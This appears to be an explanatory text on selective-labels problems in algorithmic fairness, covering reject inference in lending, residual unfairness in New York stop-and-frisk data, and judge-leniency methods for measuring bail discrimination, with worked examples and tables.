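Kozodoi and colleagues trained scoring models in several ways and tested them on the random approvals. AUROC measures how well a model ranks good loans above bad ones. The last column shows the average share of bad loans if the lender approves the best-ranked 20% to 40% of applicants.

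| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUROC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Model approval and repayment together (Heckman) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweight the approved applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Impute outcomes for selected rejections | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Counting every rejected application as a bad loan did worst, even though most of those loans probably would have been bad. This method replaces the repayment outcome Y with the past decision D for rejected applicants, so the model partly learns to imitate the old approval decisions.

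The researchers' own method performed best. It leaves out the rejected applicants who least resemble borrowers, because overlap is worst for them and predictions are unreliable, and those who most resemble borrowers, because they add little information. It then imputes outcomes only where a simple model gives a very high or very low risk. The improvement is small. Only three of the eight other methods the researchers tried ranked above ignoring the rejections on average across four performance measures, and only slightly. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) also calls the practical benefit of reject inference questionable, and warns that when there are hidden reasons for rejection, the result depends on untestable expert judgments.

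Missing outcomes caused more error when the researchers measured a model's accuracy. AUROC estimates based only on approved applicants were typically off by 0.12, much larger than the differences between most of the methods. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error to 0.01 by repeatedly drawing random outcomes for rejected applicants from default probabilities based on earlier scores, then averaging the results. The correction is only as good as those scores, but even a rough guess about rejected applicants can be better than leaving them out.

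### Searching among equally accurate models

A lender may want a model that treats groups more equally without losing accuracy. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) developed a way to search for one in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. Their method uses the fact that many models can be about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for individuals, and so for groups.

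Their method first fills in the missing outcomes, in one of two ways. Both use a model of default fitted to funded loans.

- **Reject inference by extrapolation** keeps the recorded outcomes of funded loans and uses predicted risks for the other applications.
- **Interpolation and extrapolation** uses predicted risks for everyone, including borrowers whose outcomes the lender knows.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same record, the lender funded 40 of them, and two of those 40 defaulted. The predicted risk is 5%. Extrapolation alone assigns 1 to the two borrowers who defaulted, 0 to the 38 who repaid, and 0.05 to the 60 applicants who were not funded. The other procedure assigns 0.05 to all 100 applicants, which keeps the average the same but removes the chance variation in who defaulted. If the predicted risks were exactly right, the paper's guarantees for fully observed outcomes would still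 hold.

The lender then sets a limit on average error, for example 1% above that of its current model. Every model within the limit counts as a good model. The search looks for

the smallest disparity(f) such that loss(f) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(current model)

where δ is the tolerance, 0.01 in this example. Disparity could be the difference between two groups' average predicted risks. To solve this, the algorithm puts a price on exceeding the error limit. It repeatedly chooses the model with the lowest sum of disparity and priced excess error, raising the price when the error is too high and lowering it when there is room to spare. The result can be a random choice between two models, so applicants with identical records may get different scores. Neither model needs a new applicant's group as an input.

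Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova assume that approval is unrelated to default among people with the same X, and that P(D=1 | x) > 0. Because they do not condition on S, their overlap requirement is weaker than one that applies within each group. A lender could meet it at some x by approving only people in group 1, but would then have to assume that applicants in group 2 with the same x would repay at the same rate.

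The method was tested on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019, all from new customers. The sensitive attribute was whether an applicant lived in a socioeconomically disadvantaged region. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Disadvantaged regions accounted for 21.7% of applications but 19.7% of funded loans, which implies funding rates of about 41% for applicants from those regions and 46% for everyone else.

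Without assumptions about the unfunded applications, the share of all applicants who would default could be anywhere from 0.9% to 56%. Applicants also influenced which outcomes are missing, because a loan counted as funded only if the bank approved it and the customer accepted the terms. People who turned down an offer may have found a cheaper loan elsewhere, in which case they were probably less likely to default than their records suggest.

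Nobody knows how the unfunded applicants would have repaid, so Coston and colleagues simulated both funding decisions and defaults from models fitted to the bank's data. Among all applicants in the test set, their search reduced the disparity between regions while keeping AUROC close to that of the most accurate models. Models trained only on funded loans had lower AUROC than those trained with either imputation procedure, and they tended to give people from disadvantaged regions higher risk scores. When the researchers evaluated the models only on funded applicants, every method appeared to have a smaller disparity than it really had.

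These results show that evaluating only funded loans can hide a disparity. The simulation had no unmeasured confounding, because it generated decisions and defaults from recorded attributes alone. Its results therefore don't establish that reject inference would be accurate at the bank.

Regulators could use the same search to challenge a model. If another model is as accurate and has a smaller disparity, the existing one is hard to defend as a business necessity. Coston and colleagues illustrate this with COMPAS, whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.19 higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among simple models with training error within 1% of COMPAS's, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.12. But the data left out defendants who stayed in jail, and the researchers did not correct for this.

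If a lender uses a strict cutoff, such an audit can compare models below the cutoff only with imputed outcomes. A model may therefore qualify as good because it agrees with the imputation rather than because it predicts repayment.

### Comparing models without imputing outcomes

Liu, Molinari and Velez ask what a regulator can conclude without trusting any imputation. They study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the combinations of error in each group and unfairness between groups that no algorithm can improve on. An algorithm is off the frontier if another is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects.

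Their test fills in each missing outcome in the way that most favors the algorithm under challenge. It counts a missing outcome as repayment if the algorithm would approve the applicant, and as default if the algorithm would reject them. If an alternative still does better, it would do better whatever the missing outcomes were.

In the two-group example, consider an algorithm that rejects everyone. It is wrong about at least 72% of group 1, the applicants who repaid. Approving everyone would be wrong about at most 28%, so it is certainly more accurate for group 1. In group 2, rejecting everyone could be wrong about as few as 9%, and approving everyone about as many as 91%. A regulator therefore cannot prove that the lender should approve more people in group 2, because nobody knows whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

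When the test finds an improvement, Liu, Molinari and Velez construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The result covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by statistical parity. It also requires some recorded repayments and some recorded defaults at every value of x. A strict cutoff violates this requirement, so the theorem does not cover it, even though the method makes no assumption about why the lender rejected people. Their other approach gives a single frontier when outcomes are missing at random and overlap holds, which also excludes a strict cutoff. Their October 2026 draft does not apply the method to real data.

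### Fairness over repeated lending decisions

A lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approves, so its current decisions determine which outcomes it can learn from later. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* studies this process. One of its fairness measures compares approval rates among people who would repay. If the lender calculates this only for approved applicants, the rate is 100% in every group and the disparity is always zero. In the two-group example, the true rate could be anywhere from 78% to 100% in group 1 and from 9% to 100% in group 2. Kallus and Zhou likewise use simulated loans to show how a fairness correction based on approved borrowers can fail for the full pool of applicants.

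Imputing the missing outcomes can also create a false difference between groups. For the share of applicants who would repay,

measured gap = true gap + r₁e₁ − r₂e₂

where r is a group's rejection rate and e is the average amount by which the model overstates repayment among its rejected applicants. If the model overstates repayment by 10 points in both groups, the estimate is 2 points too high for group 1 but 9 points too high for group 2. Group 2 then looks 7 points better relative to group 1 than it is, although the model is equally wrong about both groups' rejected applicants.

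The paper assumes that approval depends only on recorded attributes, and that anyone the current policy might reject had some chance of approval under an earlier policy. Its algorithm adds a penalty when approved and rejected applicants become too different, which encourages the lender to keep approving some uncertain applicants.

In a simulation, each person had a credit score from 1 to 10 that rose after repayment and fell after default. The algorithm kept the average disparity in approval rates among people who would repay at 0.03, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for four methods that either ignored fairness or measured it only among approved borrowers. But it earned roughly 60% less profit. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money, and the lender using the algorithm ended with about 1,246, while the others ended with about 1,625 to 1,630.

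### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can create overlap by drawing lots to approve some of the applicants it would otherwise reject. Unlike approvals made at a loan officer's discretion, these approvals cannot depend on hidden judgments about the applicants.

Suppose each group in the earlier example has 1,000 applicants, and the lender approves 5% of those it would normally reject. That adds 10 loans in group 1 and 45 in group 2. If 27 of the 45 borrowers in group 2 repay, the estimated share of the whole group who would repay is

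0.09 + 0.90 × 27/45 = 0.63

with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.76. Without the random loans, the range was 0.09 to 0.99. This is a large gain from 45 loans, but they can support only an estimate for the group as a whole. Predicting repayment separately at each score would take many more.

The lender pays for this information through defaults. At Monedo, a bad rate of 66% instead of 39% means about 530 extra bad loans among the 1,967 random approvals. Kozodoi and colleagues assumed an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and, in one scenario, a loss of half the amount owed after a default. On those figures, the extra bad loans would cost about $117,000. The loan terms come from US statistics, so this is only a rough guide to what Monedo paid. A mortgage lender would lose much more per default.

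Random approvals are risky for borrowers as well as the lender. An applicant who would otherwise have been rejected gets a loan and a better credit record if they repay, but a debt and a worse record if they default. In the simulation with scores from 1 to 10, repaying raises a borrower's score by one point and defaulting lowers it by one, so random approvals raise scores on average only if more than half of the borrowers repay. Probably only 16% to 27% of the applicants Monedo rejected would have repaid. The group that the lender had excluded would also get most of the experimental loans, 45 of 55 in the example, and so most of the benefits and harms.

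A lender can reduce the cost of random approvals by limiting them to applicants close to the cutoff. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* tested a similar compromise, in which the simulated lender always rejected anyone whose approval probability was below 25%. The lender ended with about 1,326 units instead of 1,246, and the disparity was 0.05 instead of 0.03. But the lender learns nothing new about the applicants it always rejects. For a real lender, I think random approvals near the cutoff are easier to justify than a lottery open to everyone, because more of the borrowers are likely to repay.

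### Legal limits on recording the sensitive attribute

All of these comparisons between groups require S for rejected applicants as well as borrowers. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex. Lenders may ask when testing their own compliance, and they must ask about race, ethnicity and sex for loans to buy or refinance a main home. The regulation also generally forbids lenders to consider race or sex in credit decisions. A lender that included race in a model to average it out would therefore face an objection similar to the one Yang and Dobbie discuss under the Equal Protection Clause.

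The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin and religion, with exceptions such as explicit consent. This prohibition does not cover data on a person's sex.

If race isn't recorded, an analyst can try to infer it from surnames and addresses, but wrong guesses make the groups look more alike. If the two groups in the example are the same size and the guess is right 80% of the time in each, the approval rates appear to be 66% and 24% instead of 80% and 10%. The lender would then overestimate the share of group 2 for which it has repayment data.

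## Police stops in New York: a fairness correction that fails outside the records

Police keep no record of the pedestrians they don't stop, whereas a lender can at least count the applicants it rejected. A fairness correction based on stop records may therefore not hold for the rest of the city's population.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, start with a predictor whose error rates are equal across groups in the records. They then apply it to the target population, meaning the people it will be used to make decisions about. Past policy sampled this population unevenly, and gaps in error rates between the groups reappear. They call these gaps residual unfairness.

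### Why equal error rates come apart

The correction comes from 2016 work by Hardt, Price and Srebro. It keeps a fitted score but gives each group its own cutoff, so that the software makes a certain kind of mistake equally often in each group. In lending, the mistake could be rejecting people who would have repaid.

Let e_s be group s's error rate in the records and E_s its error rate in the target population. The correction makes e₁ equal to e₂, so

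E₁ − E₂ = (E₁ − e₁) − (E₂ − e₂)

The remaining gap is the difference between the two groups' shifts in error rate. If the error rate rises by five percentage points in both groups, there is no gap. If it rises by five points in one group and 15 in the other, the gap is ten points. This arithmetic holds whatever caused the shifts, but it doesn't explain why they would differ.

Kallus and Zhou illustrate this with 100,000 simulated loan applicants in two equal groups. The records contain each applicant's number of bank accounts and missed payments. People in the disadvantaged group have fewer accounts and more missed payments on average. The lender approves each applicant with a probability equal to that person's chance of repaying, so its decisions depend only on the records.

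We can calculate the size of the effect from these settings. Suppose the software scores applicants by their true chance of repayment, and the correction sets the cutoffs so that 20% of past borrowers who repaid would score below them.

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 67% | 33% |
| Of these, approved in the past | 76% | 54% |
| Past borrowers who repaid, rejected by the software | 20% | 20% |
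| All applicants who would repay, rejected by the software | 30% | 39% |

Good borrowers in the records have better credit histories than good applicants in general, because the lender preferred people with better histories. The difference is larger in the disadvantaged group, where more of the people who would repay have weak histories. The error rate for that group therefore rises by about 19 points, compared with about 10 for the other group.

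Kallus and Zhou's own score ignores the applicant's group, but the result is similar. When their correction equalizes the two groups' approval rates among good past borrowers at any level between 58% and 95%, it disadvantages the second group in the full pool.

The repayment model gives the right probability for every applicant, so it is not the source of the problem. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains that a model can remain correct when applied to everyone rather than a selected population, while its average performance still changes. This happens because an error rate is an average over people, and selection changes which people are included.

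### When the gap appears and when it does not

Kallus and Zhou attribute the gap to "disparate benefit of the doubt". A lender might approve creditworthy people with weak histories in one group but insist on strong histories in the other. The second group's creditworthy borrowers then have much stronger histories than its creditworthy applicants, so a cutoff based on those borrowers is too strict.

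Which group the correction disadvantages depends on how the institution selected people, as Kallus and Zhou show with real credit card data. They split cardholders at the median age, about 32, and removed the tenth with the lowest incomes from the training records. Over a range of cutoffs, the correction then disadvantaged younger people. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, it disadvantaged older people. Younger people had lower incomes but also smaller households, so the two filters affected the age groups differently.

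No gap appears if selection depends only on group. If police stopped one in ten Black pedestrians and one in fifty white pedestrians at random, each group's records would be a representative sample of that group, and the correction would also work outside the records. Kallus and Zhou prove this, and note that real selection usually depends on other attributes too.

Selection can also depend on the outcome without creating a gap. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a disease that becomes more common in one group while the symptoms of sick people and of healthy people stay the same. They prove that equalized odds carries over exactly, because each error rate is an average over only the sick or only the healthy. Statistical parity generally does not carry over, because it compares the overall share of each group that the model flags,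 and a useful model flags more people when more are sick.

This helps to explain an apparently opposite result in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019). In that paper, the training data contain too few positive examples from one group, and requiring equal opportunity can recover the most accurate classifier for the true population. Those positive examples are missing at random, so the remaining ones are still representative. Past lenders and police officers rarely select people at random, because they look at the same attributes the predictor uses.

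### Predicting weapons from stop records

Under New York's stop, question and frisk program, police could stop people in public on reasonable suspicion of a crime, question them and sometimes search them. They stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of stops produced no evidence of a crime. After each stop, officers had to file a report describing the person, the place and the reasons for the stop.

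Kallus and Zhou used records of stops for suspected possession of an illegal weapon. They fitted a logistic regression to estimate the chance that the person was innocent, meaning that a search would find no weapon. Its inputs included the precinct, the person's sex and 30 possible reasons for suspicion. They imagined that police would use the model to choose whom to stop and search. They took race as S and corrected the model so that it targeted the same share of innocent people in every racial group.

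| Group | Innocent people targeted, in the records | Innocent people targeted, in the city | Armed people missed, in the records | Armed people missed, in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 19% | 13% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 26% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 13% | 12% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 22% | 11% |

The error rate for innocent white Hispanic people rises by nine points and the rate for white people does not change, so the formula gives a gap of nine points. The model is also nearly twice as likely to miss an armed white person as an armed white Hispanic person.

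Kallus and Zhou also tried the stricter equalized odds correction. In every group in the records, the model then targeted 14% of innocent people and missed 20% of armed people. In the city, it targeted 15% of innocent white people and 22% of innocent white Hispanic people. Compared with the first correction, the gap is smaller, at seven points, but the model wrongly targets a larger share of every group.

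### Reweighting the stops to match the city

The figures for the city are estimates, because nobody searched a random sample of New Yorkers. Kallus and Zhou calculated them by giving each stop a weight:

weight = share of city residents with this race and precinct / share of stops with this race and precinct

This works like the inverse-probability weights for child-welfare calls, except that the comparison must come from outside data. Kallus and Zhou used the Census Bureau's 2010 American Community Survey and matched census blocks to police precincts. To estimate a group's error rate, they added up the weights of the innocent people in that group's records whom the model would target, then divided by the total weight of all innocent people in those records.

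Suppose police stopped 500 innocent people from one group, 400 in precinct A and 100 in precinct B. The model would target 5% of those in A and 30% of those in B, or 10% overall. If half of the group's residents live in each precinct, each stop in B should count for more than each stop in A, so that the two precincts have equal weight. The reweighted rate is then the average of 5% and 30%, which is 17.5%.

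Multiplying all of a group's weights by the same number would not change the group's rate. The calculation therefore adjusts for differences between where police stopped members of a group and where the group lives, but not for how often police stopped the group overall. If officers had stopped Black residents twice as often in every precinct, the estimates for Black New Yorkers would be the same.

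The weights give the right answer only under two assumptions. The first is that data are missing at random, which reject inference also assumes. This fails if officers acted on impressions that the form does not record, as they probably did.

The second assumption is harder to defend. Kallus and Zhou assume that, within each precinct and race, the other attributes, including the reasons for suspicion, have the same distribution among residents as among the people stopped. If officers in precinct B stopped only people who behaved very suspiciously, that would explain why the model targets 30% of them, but most residents of B do not behave that way. If the model would target only 5% of innocent residents in either precinct, the true rate for the group is 5%, and the rise from 10% to 17.5% is an artifact of the method.

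Something like this may have happened in New York, since every group's estimated rate rose or stayed the same. If police mostly stop people who look more suspicious than average, we would expect the model to target a smaller share of innocent people in the city than in the records. The table is therefore good evidence that the correction depends on which precincts the records come from, but weak evidence about how many ordinary New Yorkers the model would target.

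Kallus and Zhou also assume that the remaining attributes are not proxies for discrimination. Yet they report that the judge in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a case about racial discrimination in the program, noted that some of the recorded reasons for stops might be such proxies. One example they give is "furtive movement". *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) found in the city's stop data that this reason was correlated with race but poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon. Two people who behave alike may therefore have different records because of their race.

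The method also requires decision overlap, meaning that police must have had some chance of stopping every kind of person in the target population. Kallus and Zhou used Laplace smoothing, which adds a small amount to each count so that no estimated share is zero. This avoids division by zero, but if police never stopped a white Hispanic person in some precinct, the records still contain no information about such people there.

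### Capping the weights at 10

Kallus and Zhou capped the weights at 10 to limit the influence of the largest ones. This makes the estimate less sensitive to chance but biases it away from the true value for the target population.

Suppose a group's records contain 980 innocent people from precinct A and 20 from precinct B, and its residents are split evenly between the two. Each stop in B then has a weight of 25. If the model targets 10% of the people stopped in A and 30% of those stopped in B, the results are

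| | Estimated rate | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 20.0% | none | 5.1 points |
| Weights capped at 10 | 15.7% | −4.3 points | 3.0 points |

With this many records, the typical total error is about five points whether or not the weights are capped. With ten times as many, the standard error without the cap would fall to 1.6 points, but the cap's bias would still be 4.3 points. A fixed cap is therefore harder to justify as the dataset grows, and the stop dataset is large. Kallus and Zhou do not report uncapped estimates, so the cap's effect on their results is unknown.

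The cap also affects the races unequally. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on new populations, includes about 506,000 of the weapon stops, more than 90% of which involved Black or Hispanic people. About a third of New Yorkers were non-Hispanic white, so the average weight on a white person's stop would be above 3. The cap would take effect wherever police stopped white residents at less than about a third of the usual rate for white people. Black people were about 64% of the stops in the training data but less than a quarter of residents, so their average weight would be below 0.4, and a weight would have to be more than 25 times that average to reach the cap. The cap therefore tends to keep the white estimate closer to the 11% in the records, which may partly explain why that estimate did not move.

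A simple remedy is to scale the weights to average 1 within each race before capping them. Without a cap, the scaling would not change any group's error rate. Kallus and Zhou list a similar within-group ratio as a valid choice.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, describe a more systematic compromise for training a model when the records contain the wrong proportions of two groups. They give the minority a share of the total weight between its share of the target population and its share of the records:

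weight share = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × share in the records

Here γ is between 0 and 1. It should be larger when the minority has few records or the groups are similar, and an analyst can choose it by testing several values on held-out data. As the number of records grows, the best γ approaches 0, which gives full weights. The theory covers training a model rather than estimating its error rates, but the trade-off is the same.

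### Searches based on unrecorded behavior

Rambachan and Roth (2019) present the main challenge to the idea that biased records lead to biased software in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. They drop the assumption that data are missing at random. In their model, officers also see behavior that is not in the data, and they search a person if the chance of finding contraband is above a threshold. Biased officers use a lower threshold for Black people.

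Suppose that people with identical records fall into three equal groups, with a 10%, 20% or 40% chance of carrying contraband. Only the officers can tell which group a person is in. They search white people if the chance is above 30%, and Black people if it is above 15%. What the software learns depends on what the analyst trains it to predict:

| Training target | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
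| Contraband, among people searched | 40% | 30% |
| The officer's decision to search | 33% | 67% |
| Contraband, counting everyone not searched as having none | 13% | 20% |

In the first row, the bias makes Black people look less risky, because officers searched some of them on weaker grounds. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and prove that the more biased the officers are, the lower the software's estimate for Black people. In the other two rows, the software inherits the bias.

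The researchers tested this on New York stops from 2008 to 2013, which included over 350,000 searches. They treated the officers' stated reasons as hidden information and varied the bias by selectively deleting searches. As the bias grew, the number of Black people in the top half of predicted risk fell when the target was contraband among people searched, and rose when it was either of the other two targets. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works with realistic attributes, but because the researchers imposed the bias, it does not show how strong the effect is in the original records.

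Bias reversal does not refute Kallus and Zhou's finding, because both effects could occur in the same records. Rambachan and Roth compare software trained on the decisions of more and less biased officers, without a fairness correction, while Kallus and Zhou test whether a fairness correction still works when the population changes. But if officers relied on impressions they did not record, Kallus and Zhou's reweighted error rates would be wrong, and bias reversal could offset some of the gap they found. Bias reversal is also less certain if the software cannot use race, unless other attributes largely reveal it.

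### Later tests on the same stops

WILDS tested whether poor results for some groups came from too little training data. It trained a model on stops from 2009 and 2010, tested it on stops from 2011 and 2012, and set a single cutoff that found 60% of the weapons. Among the people the model flagged, 13.5% of Black pedestrians and 36.2% of white pedestrians had a weapon. Training only on Black pedestrians did not help, as their figure was then 13.1%.

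These results cover only people whom police stopped, so they do not test Kallus and Zhou's estimates for the city. However, they reveal a problem that reweighting cannot solve, because the recorded attributes seem to predict less accurately who is armed in some groups. Among flagged people, 7.5% in the Bronx had weapons, compared with 22.4% in Manhattan. This difference fits the suspicion that the grounds for a stop varied between places, although different rates of weapon carrying could also contribute.

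Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, used stops from 2008 to 2012 to estimate officers' thresholds for making a stop, meaning how likely they had to think it was that someone was carrying contraband. They compared stops in daylight and darkness at times of day that are light in some seasons and dark in others. Officers find it harder to see a person's race in the dark, so racial bias should shrink. An existing test, applied separately to daylight and darkness, estimated very different levels of risk for the same racial group. Yuan and Ye's version requires the levels to be the same in both and the thresholds to be no higher in darkness.

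Both versions found that police favored white people, which suggests a kind of bias within precincts that Kallus and Zhou's weights cannot detect. But the finding also relies on census counts of residents, and most people on the street in Times Square live somewhere else.

Even with a better census, analysts would still have to decide who belongs in the comparison. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Fragility of Fairness* that analysts should state which population a fairness measure is meant to describe, and that at minimum it should be the population in which the model will be used. For software that guides stops, that population is the people officers encounter on patrol, which will change if the software sends officers to different streets.

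Even without good data on that population, an analyst can calculate how much selection would overturn a fairness result. Fawkes and colleagues provide a method that needs only each person's group, outcome and prediction. They found selection bias in 85% of the benchmark datasets they reviewed, and showed that even modest biases can leave a very wide range of possible values for common fairness measures. Of the measures they tested, statistical parity was the most robust and predictive parity the most fragile.

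## Bail: learning from differences between judges when some defendants are rarely released

In New York City, a bail judge usually spends only a few minutes on a case before deciding whether to release the defendant until trial. D is 1 if the judge releases the defendant. Y is 1 for misconduct, meaning the defendant misses a court date or is arrested again before the case ends. Nobody can observe this for defendants who stay in jail, so the target is P(Y(1)=1 | s, x), the chance of misconduct if a defendant with given s and x is released.

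Adjusting for recorded attributes is not enough here because judges, like loan officers, act on impressions that nobody records. Decision overlap is also limited, because the city's judges almost always deny bail in cases of murder, kidnapping or arson. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants may not be eligible for bail at all, and overlap fails completely for them.

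Police stop records have the same two problems. But a bail court has many judges, who see nearly the same mix of defendants and release very different shares of them. Researchers can use those differences to learn about the missing outcomes.

### Judges who draw from the same pool

New York assigns judges to day and night courthouse shifts on a rotating schedule. Defendants usually appear soon after their arrest, so police officers and lawyers can hardly predict which judge will hear a case. Among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment is close to random. If one judge releases 90% of them and another releases 60%, the gap is due to the judges rather than the defendants.

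Economists use the judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the decision but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. Because a lottery assigns cases to judges, the unrecorded factors that judges act on are about equally common in every judge's caseload. Researchers can therefore compare whole caseloads instead of comparing released defendants with detained ones.

Suppose three judges each hear 2,000 cases:

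| Judge | Released | Misconduct | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,200 (60%) | 120 | 10% |
| Middle | 1,500 (75%) | 195 | 13% |
| Lenient | 1,800 (90%) | 288 | 16% |

Misconduct rises with leniency because more lenient judges release riskier people.

### Testing software against judges by contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which compares software with judges without filling in any missing outcomes:

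1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released.
2. Rank them by the software's prediction of risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the share still released matches a stricter judge's release rate.
4. Compare misconduct among the remaining defendants with misconduct among those the stricter judge released.

To match the strict judge's release rate, the software has to remove 600 of the lenient judge's 1,800 defendants. Suppose 198 of those 600 committed misconduct. The remaining 1,200 include 90 who did, compared with 120 for the strict judge. The software has cut misconduct by a quarter, and the comparison uses only recorded outcomes.

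Contraction cannot test a release rate above the most lenient judge's, and it depends on how many cases that judge heard. It also favors the software, because the lenient judge has already screened out 200 people, perhaps using information the software lacks. If the software worked alone, it might release 80 of them in place of 80 others. Misconduct could then be as high as 170, worse than the strict judge's 120. A good result therefore supports using the software to tighten a lenient judge's decisions, but is weaker evidence for replacing judges.

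*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and notes that Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi extended it to immigration detention. More formal methods now exist. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving such heuristics and demonstrating their methods in criminal justice.

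*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of software with bail judges. It uses several strategies to deal with the missing outcomes, including the near-random assignment of cases to judges in New York City. In a policy simulation, software reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the software could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

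New York's judges detained about 27% of defendants in these years, so a 41.9% cut would mean detaining about 16%. Some judges were already that lenient, so the cut is less surprising than it sounds. However, software that re-ranks all defendants would release some whom judges had jailed, and predicting their behavior requires further assumptions. Judges may also have aims other than preventing the outcome the software predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues checked violent crime and racial disparities partly for this reason.

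### Extending the line to full release

Researchers use contraction to study release rates lower than the most lenient judge's. To estimate the average risk of all defendants, they have to extrapolate to higher rates. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the average risk in the whole pool. No such judge exists, but the three judges' rates can suggest what that misconduct rate would be.

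In the table, misconduct among released defendants rises by three percentage points for every 15-point increase in the release rate. The lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, and 16% of those released commit misconduct. Extending the straight line to full release adds two points, which gives an estimate of 18%.

That estimate of 18% implies that 36% of the 200 people whom the lenient judge jailed would commit misconduct if released. Across all 2,000 defendants, 18% is 360 people. The lenient judge's released defendants account for 288 of them, which leaves 72 among the 200. The lenient judge released 300 more people than the middle judge and saw 93 more cases of misconduct, or 31 per 100 extra releases. A rate of 36% for the remaining 200 is therefore plausible, but it is still a guess. If the rate were 60%, the average for all defendants would be 20.4%.

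The straight line also cannot be right at every release rate, since it predicts −2% misconduct for a judge who releases almost nobody. It only has to be accurate between the most lenient judges' release rates and full release, but there are no data in that range.

The choice of curve matters more when the data are noisy. The three points lie exactly on a line, so a quadratic curve through them also gives 18%. If the middle judge's rate had been 12% instead of 13%, a difference that chance could easily produce, the best straight line would give 17.7% and a quadratic curve 19.8%. With 2,000 cases per judge, the standard error of the estimate at full release is about 1.1 points for the line and 2.5 points for the quadratic curve.

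The estimate for each racial group also depends on having judges who are lenient toward that group. Suppose the table describes white defendants, and the same judges release 50%, 60% and 70% of Black defendants, with misconduct rates of 12%, 14% and 16% among those released. A straight line gives 22% for Black defendants, but it extends 30 points beyond the data, compared with 10 for white defendants. If half of the defendants in each group jailed by the most lenient judge would commit misconduct if released, the true averages would be 19.4% for white defendants and 26.2% for Black defendants. The line would understate white defendants' risk by 1.4 points and Black defendants' risk by 4.2 points. The true gap between the groups would be nearly seven points, rather than the four points estimated from the lines.

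### Release rates among people with the same risk

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses this extrapolation to measure discrimination, meaning that a judge releases white and Black defendants at different rates even though they would behave the same way after release (the same Y(1)). Comparing people with the same Y(1) can capture bias in the records themselves, which the charging study by Gaebler and colleagues could not do because it compared people with the same recorded attributes. If biased policing gives Black defendants longer records and a judge relies heavily on records, this comparison counts the resulting gap in release rates as discrimination.

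Nobody knows Y(1) for detained defendants, but the judge's release rates require only the average risk in each group, μ_s = P(Y(1)=1 | s). Among people in group s who would not commit misconduct, a judge's release rate is

P(D=1, Y=0 | s) / (1 − μ_s)

and among those who would, it is

P(D=1, Y=1 | s) / μ_s

Each numerator comes from the judge's own records, and each denominator is the same for every judge because of the lottery. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases from each group, and extrapolating across all the judges gives an average risk of 20% for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants.

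| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 680 | 560 |
| Released, misconduct | 120 | 150 |
| Overall release rate | 80% | 71% |
| Release rate among people who would not commit misconduct | 680/800 = 85% | 560/700 = 80% |
| Release rate among people who would | 120/200 = 60% | 150/300 = 50% |

The judge releases white defendants more often in both of the last two rows, by five and ten points. Average risk in the two groups together is 25%, so Arnold and colleagues would weight the five-point gap by 0.75 and the ten-point gap by 0.25, which gives 6.25 points of discrimination. The other 2.75 points of the overall nine-point gap come from the difference in risk.

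If the extrapolation were wrong and Black defendants' average risk were 40%, the same calculation would give less than one point. An error in estimating average risk can therefore look like discrimination or hide it.

### Racial discrimination in New York City bail decisions

Arnold and colleagues analyzed 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Comparing cases from the same court and time reduced the gap from 7.2 to 6.8 percentage points. The researchers then fitted three kinds of curve, including a local linear one, which relies most on the judges who released the largest shares of defendants.

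| Curve | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

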